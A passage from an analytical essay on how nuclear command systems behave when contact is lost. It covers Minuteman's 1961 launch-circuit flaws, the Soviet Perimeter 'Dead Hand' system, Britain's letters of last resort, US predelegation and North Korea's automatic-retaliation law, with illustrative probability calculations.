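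The effect of this rule is easy to calculate if the centers behave independently. Suppose that over some period each has a one in a thousand chance of wrongly sending a launch order. If one order were enough, the chance of a false launch would be about one in 200. With two required, there are ten possible pairs of centers, so it falls to about

10 × (1/1,000)² = 1/100,000.

Suppose an attack has a one-half chance of destroying each center. At least two of the five would survive about 81 percent of the time. If all five had to agree, the squadron could fire only about 3 percent of the time.

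Defense Department officials were uneasy about the missile before it entered service. John Rubel, a senior research official in the department, wrote to the Air Force about it in November 1960. The following summer, a committee of scientists, engineers and officials led by James Fletcher examined the launch system. Its findings appear in the U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961).

The committee did not believe that people fail independently. It noted that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers come in spurts, and thought that crews in similar surroundings might also behave alike. During maintenance, one person could reach the decoders in a silo, learn the launch codes and, given enough time, cast both votes and fire the whole squadron. The committee wanted more guards to accompany maintenance workers, and decoders that erased their codes as soon as anyone opened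 the equipment.

The committee was also sceptical of the Air Force's extremely low calculated odds of an accidental launch. About 1,000 wires ran from each control center. Nobody knew how a nuclear blast would affect the cables, and nobody could work out every fault that corrosion and short circuits might cause. The committee thought the chance that analysts had missed the worst fault was much greater than the calculated chance of an accident, so odds that small had "very little meaning".

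For example, suppose engineers calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one in a hundred chance that they have overlooked a fault that would cause a launch one time in a thousand. The overlooked fault adds a risk of one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure. Analyzing the known faults more precisely would barely change the total.

### A cancelled order that left the missiles primed

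The most revealing fault was in the feature for cancelling a launch. If one control center sent a launch order and another sent an "inhibit" order, the missiles stayed primed instead of returning to their normal state. A single launch order from a different center would then fire them. Someone had to take action at every silo to restore the normal requirement for two launch orders.

The inhibit order therefore stopped the immediate launch but made a later one more likely. With the same one in a thousand chance per center, the risk from the other four centers would be about one in 250, or 400 times the normal risk. The real increase could have been larger, because the first order would have created an emergency. The committee expected the crews to be "quite trigger happy" and worried that one disturbed officer could now act alone.

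It recommended that the system reset itself after a short delay. The delay had to be long enough for an inhibit order to work and short enough to avoid leaving the missiles primed. It also warned that the circuit must not let one officer block a launch permanently, since that would let one person disarm the squadron.

The committee was also concerned about the decoder wheel, a moving part of the mechanism in each silo that checked incoming launch codes. Because it thought accidents were possible, it wanted crews to monitor the wheel's position at all times and said no missile should go on alert without some form of monitor. A wheel can stay where it stops, so a partial movement toward launch might otherwise go unnoticed. The committee also wanted the decoder to refuse further attempts for at least a minute after receiving a wrong code. If the decoder could otherwise accept one attempt a second,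 a one-minute delay would make random guessing 60 times slower.

Its main remedy was a second barrier, the Launch Enable System, which would keep every missile disabled until an enabling order arrived over a network separate from the launch circuit. A fault in the launch circuit alone could then no longer fire a missile.

The committee had first considered putting people in a protected room beside each silo, where they could cut the power to the igniter and the silo door with a switch. The Air Force office in charge of the missile estimated that this would double the operating cost over five years. It also argued that engineers might become less careful about the rest of the system, which the committee thought better training could prevent. As a compromise, a motor at the silo would work the switch on command from the control center. This was much cheaper, but it again required a long cable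 and put the enabling controls in the same room as the launch controls.

According to the committee, the riskiest time would be between the activation of the first missile and the completion of the first group of 50, because several of the squadron's safety rules would not yet apply. SAC put its first Minuteman on alert on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis.

### What happens when a missile crew goes silent

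Minuteman crews still enable a missile before they launch it. Air Force Global Strike Command, which now runs the force, quotes an officer who compares enabling to cocking a pistol. Two crews must then each send a launch vote, though the second vote can come from an airborne command center instead, according to *Countdown to Doomsday*, the National Park Service's history of the control centers.

The aircraft are there in case an attack kills the crews underground. When SAC first launched a test missile on a command from an aircraft, in 1967, at least one surviving control center still had to cooperate. The present system can work without a response from the crews. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* explains that every six hours crews must answer a prompt with what amounts to a stand-down order. If they do not respond within ten minutes, the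 missiles' electronics begin checking for a launch command from an aircraft. The missiles still need a valid code to launch, and Robert Hopkins, a retired Air Force pilot and historian, notes that any other control center can answer the prompt.

On 23 October 2010, an Air Force control center in Wyoming lost communication with 50 missiles for nearly 45 minutes, as Cronk (2010) reports in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010), an airborne command post could still have launched them, but the crews on the ground could not. No missile moved toward launch, and the crews restored normal operation.

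Minuteman is therefore fail-safe as a whole, because losing contact does not fire the missiles. But the cancelling circuit of 1961 left them one order away from launch, and today a crew's silence opens another route for a launch order to reach them.

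## Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership is lost

When a Minuteman crew goes silent, someone else still has to send a valid launch order. Under the Soviet Perimeter system, a reserve command post could give the launch order on its own if the country's leaders had prepared for this in advance. Losing contact with Moscow was one of its grounds for doing so.

Strictly speaking, Perimeter is only the part of the Soviet retaliation system that delivers the order, using missiles that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. Newspapers usually call the whole system "Perimeter" or the "Dead Hand". Much of the argument about whether the Soviet Union automated retaliation comes from confusing delivering the order with deciding to give it.

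### A force that cannot fire in peacetime

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, finds no sign that Soviet bombers ever patrolled with nuclear weapons aboard. Early Soviet missiles were also on duty without warheads. A separate military directorate stored the warheads and would have fitted them only after receiving an order.

This changed in the second half of the 1960s, when the Soviet Union began putting missiles in silos with their warheads already installed. Rival design bureaus fought over how the country should use the missiles, a dispute known as the "small civil war". A high-level commission recommended riding out an attack and then retaliating with whatever survived. Planners also considered launching on warning but decided against it, partly because the country had no radars close to American launch sites, so its leaders would learn of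 an attack too late to make a careful decision. Satellites could later confirm an attack, but they added little time.

A force that waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating needs a command system that still works after them. The system's designers also worried about unauthorized launches. Gennady Khromov, a Soviet defense-industry official, told Podvig that they wanted such a launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. No test could confirm a probability that low, so it is best read as a goal.

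### From the alarm to the launch order

In peacetime, Soviet forces could not physically carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to send the preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order and presumably also removed some safety locks.

In Podvig's reconstruction, the procedure begins when the early-warning system raises an alarm and grades it, for example as "a single target" or "a massive launch". The duty officer at the General Staff, the top military headquarters, sets up a conference call, which probably has to include the head of state, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agree on what to do, they send the preliminary command from their portable terminals, the "nuclear suitcases". This command does not launch any missiles, so the leaders do not need to be certain that the attack is real.

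The General Staff then waits for proof, which would normally be nuclear explosions on the country's territory. After that, the leaders can order a launch or decide against it. Podvig, drawing on Khromov, thinks they might not have retaliated for a single missile or even a single explosion, because they could have taken it for an accident.

The preliminary command also provides for the leaders' death during this wait. It authorizes at least one reserve command post to order a launch if certain conditions hold:

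preliminary command **and** confirmed nuclear explosions **and** loss of the leadership **and** loss of the General Staff's central command post

| Preliminary command sent? | Explosions confirmed? | Contact with Moscow? | Default at the reserve post |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Nothing happens, because the forces cannot execute an order |
| Yes | No | Yes | Wait |
| Yes | No | No | Still wait |
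| Yes | Yes | Yes | Leave the decision to the leadership |
| Yes | Yes | No | The post may order a launch |

Silence therefore counts as a ground for launch only after the leaders have sent the preliminary command, and even then it is never sufficient by itself.

*Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) gives a similar list and adds a time limit. Thompson's main source was Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had helped build Perimeter. Once a senior official had switched the system on, it monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of an explosion. If it detected any, it checked for a working link to the General Staff. If the link was working and no more signs of attack appeared for a set period, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shut down. If the link was down, launch authority passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.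 The automatic shutdown is a useful feature that the Minuteman of 1961 lacked.

Because Perimeter requires every condition to be met, a fault can cause a launch only if all of them appear to be met. A broken cable from a radiation sensor makes a launch less likely, because the post receives no evidence of an explosion, while a broken cable to Moscow makes one more likely, because the silence suggests that the leadership is gone. A nearby nuclear explosion would also silence a sensor, so an engineer might be tempted to count a dead sensor as evidence of attack, but then a broken sensor cable would make a launch more likely.

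### Missiles that carry the order

An attack that destroyed Moscow would probably also cut the cables and disable the radio stations that normally carry a launch order. A command missile can still deliver the order by flying over the missile fields and broadcasting it directly to individual silos.

David Hoffman, an American journalist who wrote a book on the Dead Hand, described part of Yarynich's work in an obituary of him in West Hawaii Today (2012). In November 1983 Yarynich spent ten days in a waterlogged tunnel inside a mountain in the Urals, trying to get a radio signal out through the rock, and succeeded. The next year his superiors assigned him to fix Perimeter, which was having problems, and it went on combat duty in 1985.

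On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart in a test of Perimeter, but saw nothing remarkable in them. Blair (1993) later explained the test in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, using interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff sent what Blair calls a "fail deadly" message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the unlock codes, which let the station act on its own, and the station then sent a launch order to a command missile at the Kapustin Yar test site. This missile flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18, a large silo-based missile, which took off toward Kamchatka in the Soviet Far East.

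According to Blair, the command missiles would be in silos or on trucks up to 600 miles from the radio station during a war. They would transmit during a flight of about half an hour, and local crews would not have to act.

Viktor Yesin, a former chief of the missile forces' main staff, said in a 2018 interview that there might not be much left to launch by the time Perimeter was used. *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* quotes the interview in translation. But even a few surviving missiles could do enormous damage. Podvig cites a Soviet document that expected only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers to survive an attack, and estimated that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States.

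### The dispute over automatic launch

In Blair's 1993 account, the reserve station was automatic except for "certain mechanical procedures", for which a small team had to be present. Electronic devices detected the break in communications and nearby explosions, then put together a launch order and transmitted it. Blair (2014) still described a "dead hand" that automated retaliation. He said it existed because Soviet leaders disliked giving generals launch authority in advance, which American presidents had done.

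Yarynich disagreed about the role of people in the system. He told Thompson that the Soviet Union had designed several fully automatic systems before 1985 and that the high command had rejected all of them. He said that in the system that went on duty, the people in the bunker *can* launch (his emphasis). Hoffman's obituary likewise describes a handful of duty officers in a buried concrete sphere who would have to decide whether to launch.

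The two accounts are not independent, because Yarynich was one of the people who told Blair about Perimeter in the early 1990s. They may differ less about the machinery than about the crew's job. Both place a few people in the bunker, and the main question is whether these people were free to refuse once the conditions were met or were there only to operate the equipment.

Other Soviet officials contradicted one another. The Pentagon contractor BDM interviewed many of them for a 1995 study, which the National Security Archive released in 2009 in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, described a system that would launch every missile automatically once leaders had activated it in a crisis. Viktor Surikov, who had worked at a missile research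 institute, said that engineers had designed such a system but that the military had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official responsible for strategic arms, said that the Dead Hand was operational by the early 1980s but not completely automatic. The work was highly secret, and some of these men may have known only part of it.

A document from the time is therefore better evidence than another recollection. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's military industry department, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. The top command would activate the system in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". Podvig published the document in 2006 on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. An official in Belyakov's position would probably not have complained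 about the lack of such a system if one had already been in service. In his 2025 paper, Podvig adds that the idea did not win enough support among the leadership and that the command system never operated in a fully automated mode.

He also has a plausible explanation for Blair's account. Missiles could leave their silos without any action by the local crews, but the system automated only the delivery of the order, not the decision to launch. The 1984 exercise showed that an order could get from a radio station near Moscow to a silo in Kazakhstan, but not whether somebody at the station had to approve it.

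The evidence suggests that Perimeter left the launch decision to a human, at least in the 1980s. It is much less clear how much protection this gave, since Podvig writes that no outsider knows how much autonomy the operators had. Thompson pointed out to Yarynich that the officer would be a soldier trained to follow checklists, alone underground, with every sensor indicating that his country had just been destroyed. Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button." A crew that always launches when the indicators show an attack adds almost no protection, but it helps more if it can check the indicators another way, such as by calling another command post.

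### The makers' case: time to wait

The people who built Perimeter defended it as a restraint on their own leaders. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists." After the United States put Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first impact. A leader who expects to die before he can answer an attack has a strong reason to launch at once. Perimeter let him send the preliminary command and wait, because a reserve post could retaliate after his death. If the warning was false, no explosions would follow and the system would stand down.

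The leader should launch only if his confidence that an attack is under way exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm of a mistaken launch and *M* is the harm of failing to respond. If waiting no longer means giving up retaliation, *M* becomes much smaller. If *M* falls from equal to *F* to a tenth of it, for example, the threshold rises from 50 percent to 91 percent.

Khromov's handwritten notes on a book about the Soviet forces support the makers' account. He wrote that leaders could order retaliation only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig concludes from this on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), that the Soviet false alarm of September 1983 was less dangerous than people usually believe, because nobody would have launched on an alert alone.

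This is the best argument for the design, and a serious one, but it is harder to show that Perimeter itself ever restrained anyone. Thompson writes that it filled this role well during the hottest days of the Cold War, but by his own account it came into service only in 1985, after some of the most dangerous years. The rule about waiting for explosions was older. The design also creates a risk, because leaders who are comfortable sending the preliminary command may send it more often, and each time they do, they remove a barrier to launch.

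### How much silence proves

Whether the conditions are strict enough depends on how often they could all appear to hold without an attack. The following figures are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose that on any given day there is a one in a million chance of an attack and a one in 1,000 chance of an innocent outage, such as a power cut or a broken cable. An attack silences the leadership 90 percent of the time. If the reserve post hears nothing, the probability that an attack is the cause is

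(0.000001 × 0.9) / (0.000001 × 0.9 + 0.001) ≈ 0.0009,

or about 0.09 percent. More than 99.9 percent of silences would be innocent, even though an attack nearly always causes one.

If the system also has sensors that detect 90 percent of attacks and give a false reading in only one of 10,000 outages, the attack term in the formula shrinks slightly, to 0.00000081, but the term for innocent causes falls from 0.001 to 0.0000001. When the post loses communications and the sensors indicate an attack, the probability of an attack rises to about 89 percent.

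This result depends on the sensors and the communication link failing for separate reasons. Suppose that in one in ten outages, a single fault both cuts the link and produces the false readings. Innocent causes then produce the full set of signals about once in 10,000 days, and the probability of an attack given those signals drops to about 0.8 percent.

| What the post observes | Days per million with an attack | Days per million without one | Probability of attack |
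|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| Silence and readings, separate faults | 0.81 | 0.1 | 89% |
| Silence and readings, shared fault in 1 of 10 outages | 0.81 | 100 | 0.8% |

The sensors are equally good in the last two rows. To keep the probability above one half, the designers would have to keep shared faults to fewer than about one in 1,400 outages. An earthquake, for example, can break cables and shake seismic sensors at the same time. It does not produce radiation, which is a good reason to require several kinds of sensor to agree, but a software error in the computer that combines their readings could defeat all of them together. Sandia faced the same problem of shared faults with its warhead safety subsystems.

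Thompson suggested that a computer virus, an earthquake, a reactor meltdown and a power cut might combine to fool the system. Yarynich's answer relied on the human crew in the bunker, but how well that safeguard works depends on the crew's ability to find out what has really happened.

The preliminary command also helps, because leaders should send it only when an attack is much more likely than usual. If the chance of an attack on such a day were one in 1,000, silence alone would mean a 47 percent chance of an attack, and silence with sensor readings would mean an 89 percent chance even with the shared fault. But a false alarm can also lead leaders to send the command, and the officers in the bunker would then overestimate the danger. Jamming, cyberattacks and hurried equipment changes could also make innocent outages more common in a crisis than in peacetime.

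### Objections to the design

The best-known objection is that a system cannot deter an enemy that has never heard of it. It comes from Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine and does not tell anyone. George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of the 1980s, told Thompson that he had never heard of Perimeter, and even the chief Soviet arms negotiator of the time had not known about it. Yarynich told Hoffman that the secrecy was "utter stupidity."

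Thompson's sources give two reasons for keeping Perimeter secret. The Soviet military feared that the United States would find a way to disable the system if it knew about it. And the system could restrain Soviet leaders as long as they knew about it, even if the Americans did not. The second reason is a fair defense of Perimeter as a restraint but not as a deterrent, because an American planner who believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation had the same incentive to try as before the system existed.

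Russia has since dropped much of this secrecy. In September 2026, the military commentator Mikhail Khodarenok told Russian state television that Perimeter would prevent any enemy from escaping retaliation by paralyzing the leadership (Tyulyubaeva, 2026, *Expert Khodarenok Explained the Purpose of Russia's "Perimeter" System*).

A second weakness is that the leaders must live long enough to send the preliminary command. If an attack killed them without warning, the reserve post would have no authority, and the missiles could not execute its order anyway. The system protects against a decapitation strike only if the early-warning network gives the leaders at least a few minutes, and Soviet warning times were short. Leaders could close this gap by leaving the preliminary command permanently in force, but then only the sensors and the crew could prevent a launch during a long outage.

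The conditions also do little to distinguish one kind of attack from another. Suppose one missile, launched by accident, hit Moscow. It could kill the leadership, destroy the General Staff's command post and set off the sensors. If the preliminary command had been sent in response to the warning, all the written conditions would be met. Living leaders might have recognized an accident or telephoned Washington to ask, but a few officers in a bunker would have much less information.

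### What is known about the system today

The system's present state is uncertain, including whether it is still in service. Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel, claimed that Russia took Perimeter off duty in June 1995. Yesin, who had been far more senior in the missile forces, said in 2018 that it was working and had been improved.

The newest evidence concerns a command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) uses Russian procurement documents to show that the military greatly expanded the site. *Russia Has Modernized the "Perimeter" Retaliatory Nuclear Strike System* (Esina, 2026) reports that large quantities of building materials went there between 2018 and 2024. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control researcher, told the journalists that Perimeter's control system is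 in the mountain.

Podvig accepts that Russia has significantly upgraded the system but rejects the word "reactivated", because the system was never deactivated. He sees no sign that the upgrade has changed the basic principles of command. Orders for building materials can show that a bunker has grown, but not what rules its operators follow.

Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, reports that one of Perimeter's developers says modernization has made it possible to launch without a final human decision, once someone has activated the system in the relevant mode. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an exiled opponent of the Russian government, founded the Dossier Center, one of the outlets behind the investigation. The developer may well know the equipment better than any outside analyst, but this is one person's testimony about a capability, and it does not show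 that Russia's leaders have chosen to use it.

It is also unclear whether Russia would still wait for explosions before retaliating. Its 2020 doctrine reserves the right to use nuclear weapons after receiving reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 amendment extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig reads this as a clear sign that launch on warning is possible, but not necessarily that Russia prefers it. The declaration may be meant to make an attacker less certain, and Russia's geography still leaves its leaders very little time to act on a warning.

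These gaps also matter outside Russia because some American strategists have cited Perimeter in calling for a US equivalent. If the developer is right, Russia now has the automatic mode that Belyakov wanted in 1985, but without the notice to the adversary that he thought should accompany it.

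## Standing orders for lost contact in Britain, the United States and North Korea

Perimeter needed sensors, a bunker and missiles that could broadcast a launch order, but a government can also set its default with only a written instruction to the people who already hold the weapons. Britain uses a sealed letter, Eisenhower gave his senior commanders secret instructions, and North Korea has a published law. The exact wording matters because somebody has to read the order, decide whether its conditions hold, and act.

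### Britain's sealed letters

After a briefing on what a Trident missile can do, a new British prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each of the Vanguard-class submarines that carry the country's nuclear weapons. According to Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026), a crew opens its letter only after concluding that Britain has been attacked and that no orders are coming. Until then the letter stays in a safe inside another safe, as The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* describes. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

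The prime minister also names a deputy who can make the decision. According to an encyclopedia article, *Letters of last resort*, the letters apply only if a nuclear strike kills both people. *The bomber will always get through* (2024), a post on the British defence blog Thin Pinstriped Line, argues that the letters are far less important than people assume. Still, an enemy planning a decapitation strike would be trying to kill both the prime minister and the deputy.

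The letters' contents are secret, but a 2008 BBC radio documentary listed the known options. UK Defence Journal gives three of them: the letter can order the commander to retaliate, order him not to, or let him use his own judgement. The fourth, according to Prindle Institute's *The Letters of Last Resort and MAD Ethics*, is to hand the submarine over to an ally. Pashby, in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains*, reports that the Ministry of Defence holds no record of the options. James Callaghan, who held office from 1976 to 1979, is the only prime minister who has discussed his thinking. He supported retaliation, reluctantly and as a last resort.

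A prime minister's letter that orders retaliation makes a British submarine fail-deadly, and one that forbids it makes the submarine fail-safe. The letter can also leave the decision to the commander, which postpones it until after the attack. An enemy cannot tell which instruction the letter contains, so a prime minister who thinks retaliation would be pointless slaughter can forbid it and still deter an attack, as long as the order stays secret. This would not work with a published rule or a machine whose settings were known.

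### How a submarine crew decides that Britain is gone

In 1983, the commanders of Britain's earlier Polaris submarines were to open a letter from the fleet commander if there had been an evident nuclear attack on the country, or if British naval communications had stopped for four hours. Taken literally, this rule let a commander open the letter after a long enough radio failure, even with no evidence of an attack.

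The current checks appear to be slower and more varied. Crews go through them in stages and listen for several kinds of radio signal. According to Arms Control Wonk (2007), in one of the last tests crews check over several days whether *Today*, BBC Radio 4's morning news programme, has gone off the air.

Waiting helps because most innocent outages end. Suppose, for illustration, that half of them end within six hours, half of the rest within the next six, and so on. About 63 percent would last longer than four hours, but only about one in 4,000 would last longer than three days. A submarine can wait that long because it is very hard for an attacker to find, but bombers on an airfield cannot wait nearly as long.

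Listening to several British stations also helps, unless the fault is on the submarine, where a broken aerial would cut off both the navy's signals and the BBC. If the crew can still hear foreign stations, they know their receiver works, so silence from Britain is stronger evidence that British stations have stopped transmitting.

Forces News repeats a report that British submarines briefly went on nuclear alert in 2004, when a power cut took Radio 4 off the air for 15 minutes. If the report is true, an ordinary fault started the lost-contact procedure, although the procedure stopped long before anyone opened a letter of last resort.

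British submarines have no permissive action links, so a crew that reached the wrong conclusion would not need a code from shore to fire. Requiring one would defeat the purpose of the letters, because the people who could send it might be dead. Keeping a code in the safe beside the letter would solve that problem but add little protection, since a mistaken crew would open the safe anyway. A captain cannot fire alone, because several crew members have to take part, but they may all misinterpret the same loss of contact.

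### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

The American government gave commanders the authority to decide for themselves whether to use nuclear weapons. The 1956 policy that made this possible, NSC 5602/1, "Basic National Security Policy" (reproduced in Wellerstein 2020), left any advance authorization to the president. In the mid-1950s, Eisenhower first approved instructions for using nuclear weapons to defend American territory against air attack. According to the National Security Archive, he soon came to support broader instructions.

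On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower signed an authorization that called for detailed instructions to commanders. A February 1957 draft, published by the documentary website The President and the Bomb, would have limited any use to the necessary weapons and military targets and required an immediate report to the president. Eisenhower approved a set of instructions in early 1959, subject to revision. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) dates his approval of the final arrangement to late 1959.

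The commanders who received this authority included the heads of SAC and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. They were allowed to respond with nuclear weapons if an attack on the United States had begun and they could not reach the president.

*Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, sets two conditions in its instructions to the Strategic Air Command (SAC). A nuclear attack on the United States must have "in fact occurred", as confirmed by procedures that the president had approved, and communication with the Joint Chiefs of Staff must be impossible. The government has not released the passage on what the commander could then do.

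These conditions were stricter than the Polaris rule of 1983. Neither silence nor a radar warning satisfied them, because the attack had to have already happened. An ordinary radio failure could contribute to a mistake only if the confirmation procedure also failed, or if a real explosion was accidental and the commander could not ask Washington about it.

As an added safeguard, the *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, published by the Office of the Historian, instructed the commander to warn the crews of his retaliatory aircraft that they might be recalled before they reached their targets. If he had launched them by mistake, he would have had some time to discover the error and call them back.

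Air defence had looser rules. Declassified papers from the Eisenhower and Johnson years confirm that presidents accepted what the National Security Archive calls the "almost automatic use of nuclear weapons for defensive purposes", for example against incoming bombers. A commander with bombers approaching had very little time to call anyone. War plans provided for thousands of these weapons, and the Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) links their danger to the authority given in advance to use them. A mistake would have set off a nuclear explosion over North America, though it would not in itself have been an attack on the Soviet Union.

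The same papers show that presidents tried to prevent impulsive use in other circumstances. The National Security Archive argues that they issued the instructions partly to reduce the danger of a catastrophic nuclear exchange. This is plausible, because a commander without instructions might improvise after an attack, and written conditions at least define what he may do. But the instructions also gave more people the power to start a nuclear war. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to the new president, John F. Kennedy, warned him that a commander facing a substantial Soviet military action might start a nuclear war on his own initiative if a communications failure at either end kept him from reaching Kennedy.

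The arrangement remained in force after the warning, but Lyndon Johnson narrowed it in October 1968. Until then, the instructions had provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing after an attack, even a small or accidental one. Johnson's changes allowed a limited response to a small or accidental attack and required a non-nuclear response to a conventional attack. There is little public record of what later presidents did.

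The 1968 change shows that asking only whether a person remains in charge can be misleading. Under the older instructions, a senior officer had to judge whether an attack had happened, but the plan gave him little choice in how to respond.

### North Korea's law of September 2022

Eisenhower kept his instructions secret, so they could not deter anyone, but North Korea published its rule in a law of 8 September 2022. The law gives the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, sole command of its nuclear forces. If an attack on that command places the command and control system "in danger", "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". According to the English text on We Are The Mighty, an American military website, the strike's targets include the enemy's command and the place where the provocation began. The strike must follow an "operation plan decided in advance".

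The clause applies when the command system is in danger, which could happen while Kim is alive and all his radios work. It does not mention lost contact, and the attack does not have to be nuclear. Perimeter's rules were much narrower and required both nuclear explosions and the loss of Moscow for the reserve post to act.

The clause is worded broadly because North Korea fears conventional weapons. South Korea has plans to destroy the North's missiles before launch and to strike its leaders. Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* describes the clause as a signal that killing Kim would not disable his nuclear forces.

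Kim had other ways to address the problem, but each would have weakened his personal control. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), published by the North Korea-focused website 38 North, examines several. Kim could name a line of successors, but an heir might become a rival or choose not to retaliate in order to survive. He could give generals conditional authority to launch, but he has often replaced senior officers and seems not to trust them. A strike plan that he fixes in advance avoids both problems because it leaves no decision to anyone else.

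### What "automatically" might mean

The "automatic" model that 38 North describes is closer to a recorded order than to a machine that launches by itself. Kim would prepare the order, and commanders would receive it in an emergency if he feared losing control. Crews might store warheads and missiles separately until a crisis. The law also sets up a command organization, whose members Kim appoints, to assist him from decision to execution. 38 North takes this as evidence that people remain involved, though it doubts that surviving officials are supposed to review the plan.

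Others read the clause differently. Lee Sangkyu, a South Korean defence researcher, argues in *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, that it describes something like Perimeter and that reading it as delegation would go too far. Ankit Panda, an American nuclear analyst, suggests in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* that a senior official might authorize the strike if Kim were killed.

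None of these analysts identifies a working mechanism. Lee thinks North Korea will probably try to build a Perimeter-like system in the long term, and notes that the country's early-warning system is weak. Cheon, writing for the Nautilus Institute before the law was passed, could not tell whether North Korea had a complete nuclear command system. The clause is therefore good evidence of what the government wants its enemies to believe, but much weaker evidence that any device would launch a missile without a human order.

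Even so, Jun Bong-geun, a professor at South Korea's diplomatic academy, warns in APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* that the clause raises the risk of nuclear use through accident, miscalculation or miscommunication. The law also requires forces to be ready to launch under any conditions, and Jun expects the command organization's role to be nominal. An officer who takes the words "automatically and immediately" seriously has little reason to spend a day checking before launching.

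### The constitutional change of 2026

In May 2026, several news outlets reported that North Korea had just adopted a rule for automatic retaliation. Fox News quoted an "updated provision", but its wording is almost identical to the 2022 law's. Andrei Lankov, a historian in Seoul, acknowledged in The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* that automatic retaliation may already have been policy. He thought American and Israeli attacks on Iran's leaders had given it new urgency.

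The new Article 89 of North Korea's constitution places the nuclear forces under Kim's command and allows him to delegate the authority to use them to the state's nuclear command organization. North Korea amended the constitution in March, and South Korea released a text in May. *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) reports that North Korea published its own text in November.

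The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) calls this the first time North Korea has mentioned delegation in connection with nuclear command. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says the article probably just makes public a wartime plan that has existed for years. Both could be true, since North Korea could have had such a plan without mentioning it.

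The wording of Article 89, "may delegate", also sets a different default from "shall be launched" in the 2022 clause. Kim has to delegate while he still can, much as Soviet leaders had to send the preliminary command. If he dies before doing so, Article 89 by itself authorizes nobody to fire, and the survivors would have to rely on the 2022 clause. Neither text explains how the two provisions fit together.

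### Human judgement and ordinary faults

| | Britain | United States, from 1959 | North Korea, from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | Signs that Britain has been attacked, including long silence | A confirmed nuclear attack and no contact with the Joint Chiefs | An attack that endangers the command system |
| Who decides | The prime minister in advance, or the submarine commander if the letter says so | A senior commander | Kim in advance, or possibly an official acting for him |
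| What they may do | Retaliate, hold back or join an ally | Respond with nuclear weapons, within limits that are still partly secret | Carry out a plan fixed beforehand |
| What might stop a mistake | Repeated checks over days | Confirmation of the attack and, for bombers, recall | No published safeguard |

A British submarine commander must judge whether the country still has a government. After that, he follows the prime minister's letter, which may give him full discretion or none. The American commanders had to establish that an attack was real, but they had better information than a submerged crew would have. The North Korean law allows the least discretion as written, but someone must still decide that the command system is in danger, and the published clause does not specify who.

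An ordinary communications fault could start the British process more easily than the other two, because silence is part of the evidence. The consequences are limited, since the early steps are to keep listening. In the American case, a fault left the commander with no one who could overrule him, but it did not authorize him to act. Under the North Korean law, a fault is not enough either, because there must be an attack.

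That protection could fail in a conventional war. The Institute for the Study of War points out that mobile missile units hiding in remote areas may lose touch with central command. If a unit's radio broke down while South Korean aircraft were bombing air defences, the crew would know that an attack was under way and would hear nothing from Pyongyang. A crew with a launch plan and usable warheads would then have to judge whether Kim was dead or its radio had failed.

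## Three warning-system failures: a dead link, a faulty chip and unusual lighting

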